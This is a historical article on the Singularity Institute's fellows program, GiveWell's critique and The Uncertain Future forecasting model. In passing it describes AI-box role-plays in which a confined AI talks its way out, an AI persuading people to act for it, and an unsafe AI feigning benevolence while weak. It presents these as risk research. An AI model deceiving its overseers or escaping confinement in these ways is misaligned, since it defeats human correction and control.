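# Singularity Institute research fellows and the Visiting Fellows program, 2007–2012

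## The institute's research staff and the Visiting Fellows program

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small California nonprofit that studied the long-term risks of advanced AI. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 to build "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals reliably match human values. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher. Michael Vassar became president in February 2009, around the time executive director Tyler Emerson left, and stayed until 2012. The institute had research fellows, who were continuing staff, and Visiting Fellows, who were volunteers. Visiting Fellows came to learn and to work on the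 institute's projects, usually for one week to three months.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described what the institute feared. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody might build an AI vastly more intelligent than people. It would probably have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it would act to make that number as high as it could. Its superior abilities would let it reshape the world to that end, and nobody could stop it. People value only a tiny subset of the outcomes such a function might score highly, so an AI built without special care would in effect wipe out humanity while pursuing something else. The institute concluded that somebody had to work out a theory of Friendliness before anybody built such an AI.

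### The research fellows

Besides Yudkowsky, the most important people in the institute's research in these years were Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk. Some of their starting dates are clearer than others. Salamon was screening applicants for the institute's summer program by the spring of 2009. That October, the host of the Singularity Summit, the institute's yearly public conference, introduced her as one of the latest additions to the research staff, according to an attendee's notes, titled *Singularity Summit*. In 2009 Rayhawk traveled with her to meetups for readers of LessWrong, the group blog on rationality Yudkowsky had just started, and co-wrote a paper for a conference that July.

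Shulman had known Yudkowsky's work for longer. In August 2005 he released the AI in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. By July 2009 he was presenting papers for the institute. De Blanc seems to have joined the research staff through the Visiting Fellows program. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, identifies him as a Visiting Fellow in its list of 2009 papers, and by February 2011 he was a research fellow.

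The best single record of what each of them was supposed to be doing is a set of notes Karnofsky made in February 2011 while interviewing Jasen Murray, who then ran the Visiting Fellows program, and others at the institute.

| Person | Work in February 2011 | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Vassar, president | Planning a "Persistent Problems Group" of experts to make sense of confusing literatures such as nutrition | About $60,000 a year |
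| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Two books on rationality, drawn from his online essays | About $80,000 a year |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | Operations | About $50,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon | Getting the group's ideas into academic publications, with Shulman | About $36,000 a year |
| Carl Shulman | The same, with Salamon | No figure |
| Peter de Blanc | A paper and a demonstration for a 2011 conference on general AI at Google | Room, board and $1,500 a month |
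| Steve Rayhawk | A position paper and a demonstration for the same conference | Room, board and $1,500 a month |
| Jasen Murray | Running the Visiting Fellows program | Room, board and $1,500 a month |

De Blanc and Rayhawk had spent the previous months surveying the literature on artificial general intelligence. The staff told Karnofsky that the academic work was meant to bring prestige and engagement with other intellectuals as much as results. Neither of the two best-paid people on the list was working directly on the theory of Friendly AI that month.

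### From summer interns to rolling admission

The institute first took summer interns in 2008. In the spring of 2009 it advertised on LessWrong for people to spend the summer in the Bay Area. The post was an exception to the site's temporary ban on discussing AI, made because summer was close. The only firm requirements were that applicants be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential).

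Salamon did some of the recruiting in person. When she and Rayhawk passed through Santa Barbara, she proposed a LessWrong meetup, and the next day she talked with Mike Blume, a graduate student in experimental particle physics. She told him that billions of lives were at stake, so a person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome did as much good, on average, as someone who saved millions outright. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence. He told the story in a 2010 interview with Kaj Sotala, another Visiting Fellow, who published it on his blog as xuenay, in *Travel diary, days 38-47*.

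Fifteen LessWrong readers gathered in a big house in Santa Clara that summer. In December 2009 the institute began accepting fellows year-round instead of only in summer. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, asked for people who got things done, seriously aspired to rationality and cared passionately about existential risk. The many optional qualifications included brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, a record of academic papers, management experience, web programming and a legal background. She also wanted people unlike the typical LessWrong reader, who might notice what the group was missing. Several capable people had never applied because they doubted they were good enough, so she asked readers with similar doubts to write anyway and let the institute decide.

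Fellows could work on decision theory and anthropic inference (how to reason from the fact that one exists to observe anything), or on academic papers about how fast AI might improve and what goals it might easily come to have. They could edit and publicize The Uncertain Future, the institute's web tool for forecasting AI. They could also improve LessWrong's wiki, write posts for the site, or make popular articles and videos about AI risk.

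The institute paid for room, board and, where needed, airfare, but offered no other stipend. One reader said he would find it hard to go a month without salary. Nineteen people had emailed when Salamon first reported a count, and she apologized for being slow to answer some of them. In the same discussion, an 18-year-old high school dropout asked which skills would make him useful. Salamon put rationality first, then one technical subject (mathematics, physics, programming or perhaps analytic philosophy), then people skills and the habit of finishing things.

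In May 2010 Salamon made a bolder pitch in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, calling the institute's work "the world's most important task" and arguing that with so few people on it, one more might tip the balance. When a commenter asked for a defense of this, another reader answered that the institute could promise nothing, but that a good outcome without luck required somebody to take responsibility, and nobody else came close to doing so. That argument assumes the work won't backfire, and a later commenter suggested it might. Publicity about AI might bring early regulation that prevented small accidents, leaving governments complacent before a large one. Without the institute, an "AI Chernobyl" might frighten them into acting in time. Somebody replied by asking what kind of rogue AI could do enough damage to alarm governments and still leave humanity alive.

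The program moved from the Santa Clara house to Berkeley at the end of November 2010. The following January, a traveler who wanted to visit asked on LessWrong, *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, and learned that the fellows were in temporary quarters and that visits were arranged through Murray. Salamon had managed the program earlier, and Murray ran it in its last months. He told Karnofsky that its "current incarnation" would end in March 2011 and that a Rationality Boot Camp would follow in June. According to Luke Muehlhauser's *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), Murray resigned at the end of that summer to pursue a business opportunity.

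### What the fellows did all day

The visiting fellows mostly decided for themselves what to work on. Sotala described them as basically free to do whatever they wanted, and said that he and some others had found this hard to get used to, though he had come to prefer it. In May 2010, Salamon asked for applicants who could walk into an unstructured environment and create useful projects for themselves and others.

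In 2010 the program introduced a points system. Blume, who had not used it himself, liked that it gave fellows a rough guide to which projects were most valuable while still letting them choose their own. Someone who had offered to help run the institute described the system more critically in the discussion under Karnofsky's 2012 post. According to him, fellows earned points for LessWrong karma (readers' votes), conference papers, cleaning the house or giving people rides, but not for other administrative work or for finding and fixing a fault in how the institute ran. When he first volunteered for such work, he was told that he was "too competent" for it and should start another business.

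He was replying to a claim that the program had existed largely to sort people into useful roles, including replacing the institute's managers. The scoring he described makes it hard to believe that this was the plan, though individual staff may have intended it. Still, it happened at least once, when Louie Helm, who had taken over some of the house's computer work from Blume in 2010, became the institute's director of development in September 2011. Salamon had tried to learn management while running the program. A commenter who remembered that period said Salamon read and practiced from "for dummies"-style books on managing people and being productive, and had little attention left for learning how to run a nonprofit.

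Blume, for example, found his role by trial and error. In the summer of 2009 he helped Steven Kaas and Andrew Hay with a paper, learned some economics and did some mathematical modeling, but concluded that others were much better at papers. He liked computers, so he became the house's technical support. He set up a private copy of LessWrong for discussing the group's projects and a virtual private network for people elsewhere. Only Salamon could drive the house's one car, which had a manual gearbox, so Blume got his license at 24. By the time of the interview he had given up his doctorate and was learning web development at a startup run by Rolf Nelson. He wanted a steady programming job, and thought his pay could feed and house two or three full-time interns.

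Thomas Colthurst came for a month in the summer of 2010 and enjoyed his stay. He helped someone learn to program in C, worked on a grant application to the National Science Foundation, proofread, and helped prepare the Singularity Summit. He also wrote a rough draft of a paper applying Goodhart's law to AI. This law from economics holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. For example, if a central bank notices that inflation and unemployment move together and tries to use one to steer the other, the link breaks down. Colthurst argued that AIs face a version of this problem, increasingly so as they grow more powerful.

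A Swedish software developer who spent five weeks of his 2009 vacation in the program called the people there the smartest and most dedicated he had ever met. He worked on the Summit's website, on The Uncertain Future and on papers with Shulman and Nick Tarleton, and returned that autumn to look for a job in the area. Another intern from that summer came back as a volunteer to write academic papers, and recommended the library. Both were commenting on Salamon's recruiting post, where disappointed fellows had little reason to comment, so their accounts are better evidence of what the program was like for people it suited than of how many it suited.

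Blume had the clearest idea of the program's purpose. He agreed with Vassar's comparison of the house to a university. Blume thought Yudkowsky hoped that humans would create a smarter being to solve the problem of existential risk, whereas the fellows program would train a large, connected community of capable people who might think of new strategies. He thought it did this fairly well, but he wanted better methods for making people disciplined and productive. On his view, a month of odd jobs and conversation was worthwhile and a count of papers would miss most of what the program produced, but this also made failure hard to detect.

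### The cost, and GiveWell's questions

The Visiting Fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, according to Karnofsky's interview of February 2011, out of total spending of roughly $500,000 a year. If the monthly figure held all year, that was more than a third of the budget. The institute's income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel.

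The notes contradict themselves about who was paid. According to one sentence, every fellow, as well as Murray, received room and board plus $1,500 a month. According to another, two sentences later, only de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray received the $1,500, and the rest received room and board alone. The second version fits better with Salamon's 2009 terms, which included no stipend, and with the $15,000 total, since ten stipends would have left nothing for rent. But the interview covered a later winter than Salamon's call, and the terms may have changed.

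The staff also told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations. Such donations were plausible, since Blume meant to support interns out of a programmer's salary and the Swedish developer planned to give away part of his. But to break even, a program costing $180,000 a year would have needed to bring in between 40 and 70 percent of the institute's income apart from Thiel's gift, and the staff offered no breakdown. They may have been counting gifts from people who would have given anyway.

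In June 2010 Karnofsky had written on GiveWell's blog that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, though he promised to learn more. In the interview he agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that Friendly AI, if it came first, would be enormously beneficial, but he did not believe that this group's work would help bring Friendly AI about. He saw little that he would call impressive, by which he meant things that many people try to do and few manage, such as patents, commercially viable inventions or publications outside philosophy. He allowed that the mission might not need any of these. But he reasoned that the case for the institute rested on its people having rare insight and rationality, and that people with those gifts ought to be able to turn them into something an outsider could recognize.

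In response, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as supporters. They said Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and had found none. They also said they were now pushing to publish in academic journals. If they had little to show so far, they said, it was partly because they had often changed direction, citing Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had dropped when he decided it was the wrong problem. The institute had canceled Flare in 2003, so it explains little about the eight years that followed. On patents and products, the staff said that anything useful for building general AI might help somebody build unfriendly AI first.

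Karnofsky was skeptical of this last point. He said that people with unique insight into AI should be able to produce something harmless and valuable along the way, such as advances in speech recognition or translation. The staff disagreed, though they said they might change their minds. They conceded that it was fair for an outsider to wait for results.

Some of the institute's supporters argued that it deserved money even if its chance of success was infinitesimal, because so much was at stake. Karnofsky regarded this as a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a big enough promised payoff can justify handing over money on any story at all. The staff agreed with him on this point and said they did not make the argument. Salamon's pitch to Blume had the same form but used a much higher probability, one in a thousand. That is an ordinary risk, of the kind people insure against, so the objection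 does not defeat the argument that sent Blume to Santa Clara if the estimate was about right. Whether it was right depends on the institute's competence, which is what Karnofsky wanted to discuss.

### Karnofsky's post of May 2012

In February 2011, Karnofsky told the institute's staff that his intuitions about AI counted for little because he knew so little about the field. He had said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind, but after they corresponded in May and June 2011, he had more objections than before. By the time he wrote his 2012 post, after many more conversations with supporters and critics, he had stopped deferring, and he argued against the institute's reasoning as well as its record.

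He supposed that the institute had built an AI it believed to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if anyone switched the AI on, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. The proof might contain a mistake or formalize the wrong notion of safety, as still happens in cryptography after decades of practice. The AI's model of the world might be wrong in a way that showed up only after it had begun to change things. He also thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed no trial run.

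Karnofsky's second objection drew the most discussion. He distinguished a "tool", which calculates which action would score highest on some measure and reports the result, from an "agent", which also carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool because it shows the user the best route, which the user can take or ignore. He argued that the two steps are easy to separate in nearly all existing software, so programmers could build a very powerful AI that performed only the first. In his view, the institute had assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, and it might be increasing the danger by encouraging work on Friendly agents. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting the mathematics right for a "tool" is not much easier, even though the word sounds safer. Another commenter argued that anyone can judge a driving route, but people would want a superhuman AI for plans too big and complicated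 for them to follow, so their approval would protect them very little. A systems administrator added that once he trusts his own question-answering scripts, he routinely turns them into programs that act unsupervised.

Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific developments. He argued that specialized AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless, like a design for Facebook made before the internet. He thought there was more than a 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

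In his criticisms of the organization, which a LessWrong user reposted separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, Karnofsky still saw too few impressive endorsements and too few tests of the staff's abilities against the outside world, as he had in the interview. He added that the institute seemed to believe in its own superior rationality without good evidence. It also seemed to publish little per person, and its core staff seemed busier with LessWrong posts and rationality training than with AI. The fellows' points system fits that description because it rewarded LessWrong karma, although it rewarded conference papers too. He also cited the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. According to Timelines, Amy Willey uncovered the theft as an intern, and the institute hired her the next month as chief compliance officer. Karnofsky advised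 donors that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it.

Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, read a draft and generally agreed. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. When he took over, he telephoned the institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had the ability to run the organization and had known it, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations had kept the institute going long enough to find Muehlhauser. Yudkowsky suggested that the recent improvements had needed more funding than earlier years provided, but Muehlhauser wasn't convinced. He pointed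 out that several of them had cost less than the apartments in downtown Berkeley that the institute had rented for its later Visiting Fellows.

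## The Uncertain Future and the forecasting of human-level AI

The Uncertain Future, which Salamon asked Visiting Fellows to edit and publicize, was a web application for estimating when human-level AI would arrive. Users entered their beliefs about computer chips, brains, wars and other matters, and the program calculated what those beliefs implied about the date. Its builders defined human-level AI as AI that could solve problems, take initiative and achieve goals in the real world about as competently as a person, whether or not it was conscious or had a sense of humor.

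Work on the project began in early 2008 with the institute's money, according to *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011). The Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a note accompanying the code, dates most of the work to the summer of 2008 and lists seven contributors. Five of them, Rayhawk, Salamon, Michael Anissimov, Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson, wrote a short paper about the project for the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Spain in July 2009. The other two were Bryan Bishop and Blume. Salamon recruited Blume only in 2009, so he probably contributed later. The institute announced the application in December 2009, while it was still in beta, and released the code under an open-source license in February 2011.

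### Single stories and broken trend lines

In the conference paper *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009), Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues complained that the best-known futurists each described one future. Ray Kurzweil, for example, gave ranges of dates for AI but no probabilities for them. Other writers were just as confident of scenarios that contradicted each other. The paper cited the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had found that people, including experts, often judge a detailed, vivid event more likely than a broader event that includes it, though it cannot be.

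Drawing a trend line avoids the storytelling, but a trend holds only while the conditions behind it last. AI might take many decades to develop, and in that time a war could interrupt research or the chip industry could hit a physical limit. Rayhawk and colleagues worried that policymakers would neglect the large category of "everything else" and be blindsided by something in it.

To take an invented example, suppose a futurist's scenario requires that chips keep improving, neuroscientists learn enough about the brain, and no major war intervenes. If each is 70 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. The chance that exactly one fails is about 44 percent, but that covers three different scenarios, such as a war and no other failure, each with a chance of about 15 percent. The futurist's scenario is still the most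 likely one, but someone who plans only for it will be wrong about two times in three. Rayhawk and colleagues said that many users of the program discovered something like this about their own "mainline" scenario.

### How the program computed a date

For most questions, the user drew a curve by choosing a best guess and a degree of uncertainty around it. Expert opinions appeared next to the question, often with a button that loaded a matching curve. On Moore's law, the doubling of computing power per dollar about every eighteen months, a user could load the views of an Intel executive who expected the trend to continue through 2029. Other buttons loaded the views of Gordon Moore, who in 2005 saw a fundamental limit 10 to 20 years away, and Kurzweil, who expected the price of computing to fall exponentially for at least a century. This design was meant to let someone who knew a lot about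 chips but nothing about nuclear war defer to experts on war and still enter their own view on chips.

The builders of The Uncertain Future described its mathematics as a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and the probability of each thing depends directly only on the causes that point to it. In the continuous-time version, things can change at any moment, at rates that depend on the current state of their causes. *Continuous Time Bayesian Network Reasoning and Learning Engine* (Shelton, Fan and colleagues, 2010) called this a compact description of a process that unfolds in continuous time. The arrows in The Uncertain Future were fixed, so users could change only the numbers.

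The calculation began with "neuromorphic" AI, meaning a software copy of the human brain in enough detail to reproduce its general intelligence. The builders explained the arithmetic in a set of help pages, beginning with *A5 Math*. For any year up to 2070, they multiplied three probabilities:

P(brain-like AI exists) = P(AI is possible in principle) × P(there is enough hardware) × P(there is enough knowledge of the brain)

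The user supplied the first number directly. The last number came from a curve for the year in which neuroscientists would know enough. The hardware estimate depended on how much computing a dollar would buy, how many dollars the best-funded project would have, and how much computing a brain-like AI would need. Hardware was sufficient once that project could buy at least as much computing as the AI would need. The builders modeled the end of Moore's law as a gradual leveling off of computing power per dollar toward a ceiling, not a sudden stop, and they converted the user's uncertainty about when the trend would end into uncertainty about the height of the ceiling.

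The program asked only one question about AI built any other way, which the user answered by drawing a curve for its arrival date. The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* explains that the program then added the probabilities for the two kinds of AI and subtracted their product, to avoid double-counting cases in which both arrived. For example, if brain-like AI had a 20 percent chance of existing by 2040 and the other kind had a 60 percent chance, the combined probability would be 68 percent.

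Users also estimated the yearly risk of a nuclear war severe enough to set research back by decades, and of other disasters on that scale, for both 2010 and 2070. The program filled in the years between. As *A8 Math* describes, it drew one number for each run to represent how disaster-prone the world was, so a world unexpectedly prone to war in 2010 remained so in 2070. Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the experts whose estimates the program offered, put the risk of war between major nuclear powers at 1 percent a year, which comes to about 45 percent over sixty years if it never changes.

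Better scientists might speed up the arrival of human-level AI. The builders considered drugs or devices that improved everyone's thinking, and "iterated embryo selection", a technique nobody had yet developed. Laboratories would turn stem cells into sperm and eggs, make embryos, choose those with the desired genes and repeat the process with cells from the chosen embryos, compressing many generations of selection into a short time. In *A9 Math* the builders assumed 100,000 ordinary researchers and measured progress in "research years". If 10,000 selected researchers were each worth five ordinary ones, and other technologies made everyone 20 percent more productive, each calendar year would contain 1.8 research years. If ten extra research years had accumulated by 2050, AI that would otherwise have come in 2060 could come then. Selected researchers counted only from the age of 20, so embryo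 selection could not speed up AI until two decades after the first such births.

According to *A10 Math*, the last graph combined the probabilities of AI and disaster, again by adding them and subtracting their product, to show the chance that something had ended "business as usual". This is a strange final result for a program meant to estimate when AI will arrive, because a user who became more worried about nuclear war would see the curve go up, though a war would delay AI. The curve for AI alone came one step earlier.

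### Objections, and the builders' replies

The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* responds to the complaint that users were making the numbers up by arguing that people can refuse to state probabilities but can't avoid acting on them. In its example, someone crossing a road watches for cars but not for falling anvils, without having collected statistics on anvils. The FAQ defines a probability as the odds at which someone would bet, and cites theorems showing that a person whose odds break the rules of probability will in some circumstances act in self-defeating ways. It also argues that people can rank events for which there is no data. For example, a human colony on Mars is more likely than one on Neptune, which is more likely than badgers building baseball stadiums on Neptune.

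This shows that such judgments contain some information, though perhaps not enough to predict when something will be invented. The theorems require only that a person's odds be consistent, and consistent odds can still be badly wrong. The builders admitted that people are usually overconfident and told users to widen their curves. They also warned about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, and advised users not to start from the program's defaults.

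The expert buttons created the same risk, and the builders had partly invented some of the curves behind them. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had said only that AI would probably come eventually but was still a very long way off. The program turned this into a curve with its midpoint in about 2098. It is also unclear how much deferring to experts helps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts with "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics that had been settled by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. Those questions covered three years at most, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts that look sixty years ahead.

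The builders also conceded a more technical problem, that the inputs might not be independent. They gave the example of a brain copy that works only if it reproduces individual neurons. Someone who learned this would raise their estimates of both the computing and the quality of brain scans required. A user might also be too optimistic about technology in general. In either case, treating the inputs as independent makes very early and very late dates look less likely than they should. The effect can be large. In the example of three steps at 70 percent each, the chance that all three happen is 34 percent if they are independent, 70 percent if they always succeed or fail together, and 10 percent if their failures overlap as little as possible.

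The builders didn't mention a related flaw. In the published formulas, the user's answer on whether AI is possible in principle affected only the brain-like kind. Someone who answered that no machine could ever be intelligent would get a zero for brain copies, but the program would still add the full curve for other kinds of AI. The formula didn't correct for this, though a careful user could do so by lowering that curve.

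The builders said they fixed the structure because they needed a model simple enough to compute, and "the world doesn't fit into a web app". They hoped eventually to build a platform on which people could add and replace parts of the model. Some of the fixed parts mattered a lot. The best-funded project had the same budget in every year of a run, so a user could not describe one that attracted more money as its results improved, as later happened in AI. The program also treated a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years, which overstates what extra people can do when each discovery depends on the one before.

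The program also devoted most of its detail to copying the brain. This is odd, because several of the opinions it displayed held that another kind of AI would come first, just as engineers built airplanes before they could build an artificial bird. For that other kind, its builders asked for a single overall guess, which they had warned against elsewhere. Forecasts of the most likely route to AI therefore lacked the two benefits they claimed for dividing a forecast into parts. Dividing it gives people a second way to reach an answer, so that a large gap between the two estimates exposes a mistake. It also helps two people who disagree find out what they disagree about.

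Hardware is easier to measure, but published estimates of how much a brain requires range from 10^12 to 10^28 operations a second, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. At one doubling every eighteen months, hardware would take about 80 years to get from the bottom of that range to the top, longer than the period the program covered. A user who entered this much uncertainty would learn little about the date of human-level AI from a precise forecast of chip prices.

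### What evolution can tell a forecaster

Another way to judge how hard AI is to build is to look at how human intelligence evolved. Several writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, had argued that if a blind process like evolution could produce human intelligence, then engineers, who can plan, ought to be able to do it too. Carl Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How hard is artificial intelligence* (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012). They noted an objection that the argument's supporters had overlooked, which is that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to ask the question.

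Suppose there are a million planets like Earth, and observers evolve on half of them if intelligence evolves easily but on only one if it is extremely hard to evolve. In both cases, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. We would therefore observe the same thing whether intelligence evolves easily or required extraordinary luck, and if it required luck, the fact that it evolved is little evidence of what engineers could do. Human brains still prove that intelligence is physically possible, which was the subject of The Uncertain Future's first question, but the objection is about how hard intelligence is to achieve.

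The objection's force depends on an unsettled question in anthropic inference. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. This favors the easy universe over the hard one by 500,000 to 1, and the objection disappears. Critics dislike this assumption because it would let someone conclude that the universe is crowded without investigating it. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, you should reason as though you had been picked at random from the observers who actually exist. They all live on successful planets, so you can't infer from your existence which universe you are in. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection fails completely on some views and loses part of its force on others.

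Even on the less favorable views, other animals provide some evidence. Octopuses, crows and elephants are fairly intelligent, and an octopus's last common ancestor with humans was something like a flatworm. Human observers could exist without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't guarantee that we would find any. In slides on the subject, Shulman inferred that evolving from the flatworm-like ancestor to the intelligence of a crow or an octopus was relatively easy. He left open two ways human intelligence might still be hard to evolve. The last step, from a chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's, might be very improbable. Or the lucky event might have been the common ancestor's development of an unusually extensible nervous system, which all these animals inherited.

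The timing of evolution suggests that most of the very hard steps toward intelligence came before animals with nervous systems appeared, a few hundred million years ago. If intelligence required several very improbable steps, then on the few planets where all of them happened before life became impossible, they would tend to be spread over the whole available period, even if some were much harder than others. Many of them are therefore unlikely to have happened in the last few hundred million years. Engineers already have computers, so they don't have to repeat earlier steps such as the evolution of the cell.

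Copying evolution's method would still be impractical. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, Bostrom and Shulman argued that Moore's law would have to continue for more than a century before computers could match the computation in the whole evolution of intelligence. At one doubling every eighteen months, a century multiplies computing power by about 10^20. Engineers could reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do, but the reduction is hard to estimate. A user of The Uncertain Future could therefore take the evolutionary argument as a good reason to think AI possible and still have little idea what date to enter.

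### Forecasts in 2026

Brain comparisons remained important for years. Ajeya Cotra used them in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). The report came with a model that let readers see other people's forecasts for its parameters, much as the 2009 program had. By 2026, forecasters could also measure how well AI did real work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a human would need. According to *AI Futures Model* (2026), readers can change the model's parameters and see how the predicted dates change.

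Other forecasters survey a panel. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a panel's forecasts for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster put the chance of this at 80 percent and the date at 2047, and the median expert said 2050. The panel also forecast a much nearer milestone, AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast for that was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

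The institute asks for probabilities as well as dates, as Rayhawk and colleagues wanted. Surveying a panel also lets it separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement among experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts. A median date hides both kinds of uncertainty, and an expert who says 2050 may still think 2035 quite possible.

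## Talks and papers on what advanced AI would do

The Uncertain Future dealt with when human-level AI might arrive. The institute's researchers also tried to work out what such an AI would do, which is hard to predict because nobody knows how to build one. In the opening talk of the Singularity Summit in October 2009, Salamon argued that some predictions were still possible.

### Salamon's four claims

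In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon argued that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us, and that a controlled one could save us. By an intelligence explosion she meant smart machines designing smarter ones until the result is far beyond human ability. She admitted that the unknowns were vast, and compared talking about AI in general to talking about every food that isn't a pineapple. But she said very different minds might still have some things in common, just as eyes and ways of storing energy would probably appear again if evolution started over. She therefore avoided arguments that relied on Moore's law or on any particular design.

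Salamon's first claim rested on the idea that, for almost any goal, some other arrangement of matter would be better than the present one. A smarter agent can think of more arrangements and find more ways to reach them. To suggest how far intelligence might exceed ours, she described AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every pattern a computer program could produce and makes predictions from those that fit its observations. No real computer could run it, but she said it could deduce the laws of physics from a video clip of the auditorium. A real AI wouldn't need a body to have large effects. If it controlled only the pixels on a screen, it could persuade people to act for it and eventually build its own tools. She thought that, past a certain point, the best way to pursue most long-term goals is to build a more intelligent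 system that shares them.

In discussing how sudden the change could be, Salamon credited Rayhawk with the point that the first AI may be hard to make but the second is only a copy. If the first one needed a million dollars' worth of computing a day, copies would be scarce. If it ran on an ordinary computer, there could be billions, and they could earn money for more hardware or do AI research. Researchers could also edit a digital mind, test the change in minutes and copy the best version everywhere, whereas raising and educating a person takes about 20 years. Each improvement would also make the AI better at finding the next one.

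The third claim follows from the first. If a powerful AI rearranges its surroundings to suit its goals, and nobody has chosen those goals carefully, most of the rearrangements would kill people. Salamon considered several reasons an AI might spare us. An AI that wanted trading partners could probably design better ones than humans. It might leave us alone as we leave ants alone, but people have left less of nature alone as they found uses for it. It might treasure human culture, or scrap it as a programmer scraps old code. Even taste varies with a creature's design, as dung beetles' liking for dung shows, so she didn't expect an AI to arrive at human values by itself.

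Salamon's hope for control depended on choosing the AI's goals in advance. Nobody could steer an intelligence explosion once it had begun, so the designers had to get it right the first time. They wouldn't have to predict every possible mind, only build one they could predict, as an engineer can build a reliable bridge without understanding every possible pile of steel. Such an AI would have no reason to change its own goals. She compared it to a person who refuses a pill that would make them want to kill people, because they don't want to kill people now.

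In the short paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman, Salamon and colleagues (2010) suggested that an AI's progress might slow because it could make the easiest improvements first and then face diminishing returns. They still expected rapid progress, partly because humans were the first species able to build a technological civilization and are possibly the least intelligent species that could. They also stressed that the danger came from indifference, not malice, and that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent while it was weak enough for people to destroy.

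*The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract by Salamon and Bostrom (2011), described how growth in humanity's productive capacity has sped up. In early human prehistory, it took about a million years for that capacity to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. The same growth took two centuries by 5000 BC and ninety minutes by 2011. They said this history shows that today's pace may not continue, though it doesn't prove that AI will speed up growth again.

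The abstract grew into a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Muehlhauser invited comments from LessWrong readers while the chapter was under peer review for a Springer anthology, part of the institute's push for academic standing. The chapter discussed at length how likely AI was and when it might come. It also went further than the 2009 talk in discussing which designs would be safe. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted a transparent design with a clearly definable utility function. They worried about AI modeled loosely on the brain and programs produced by artificial evolution, because these might have no clear "slot" in which to put a goal.

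### How sudden an explosion would be

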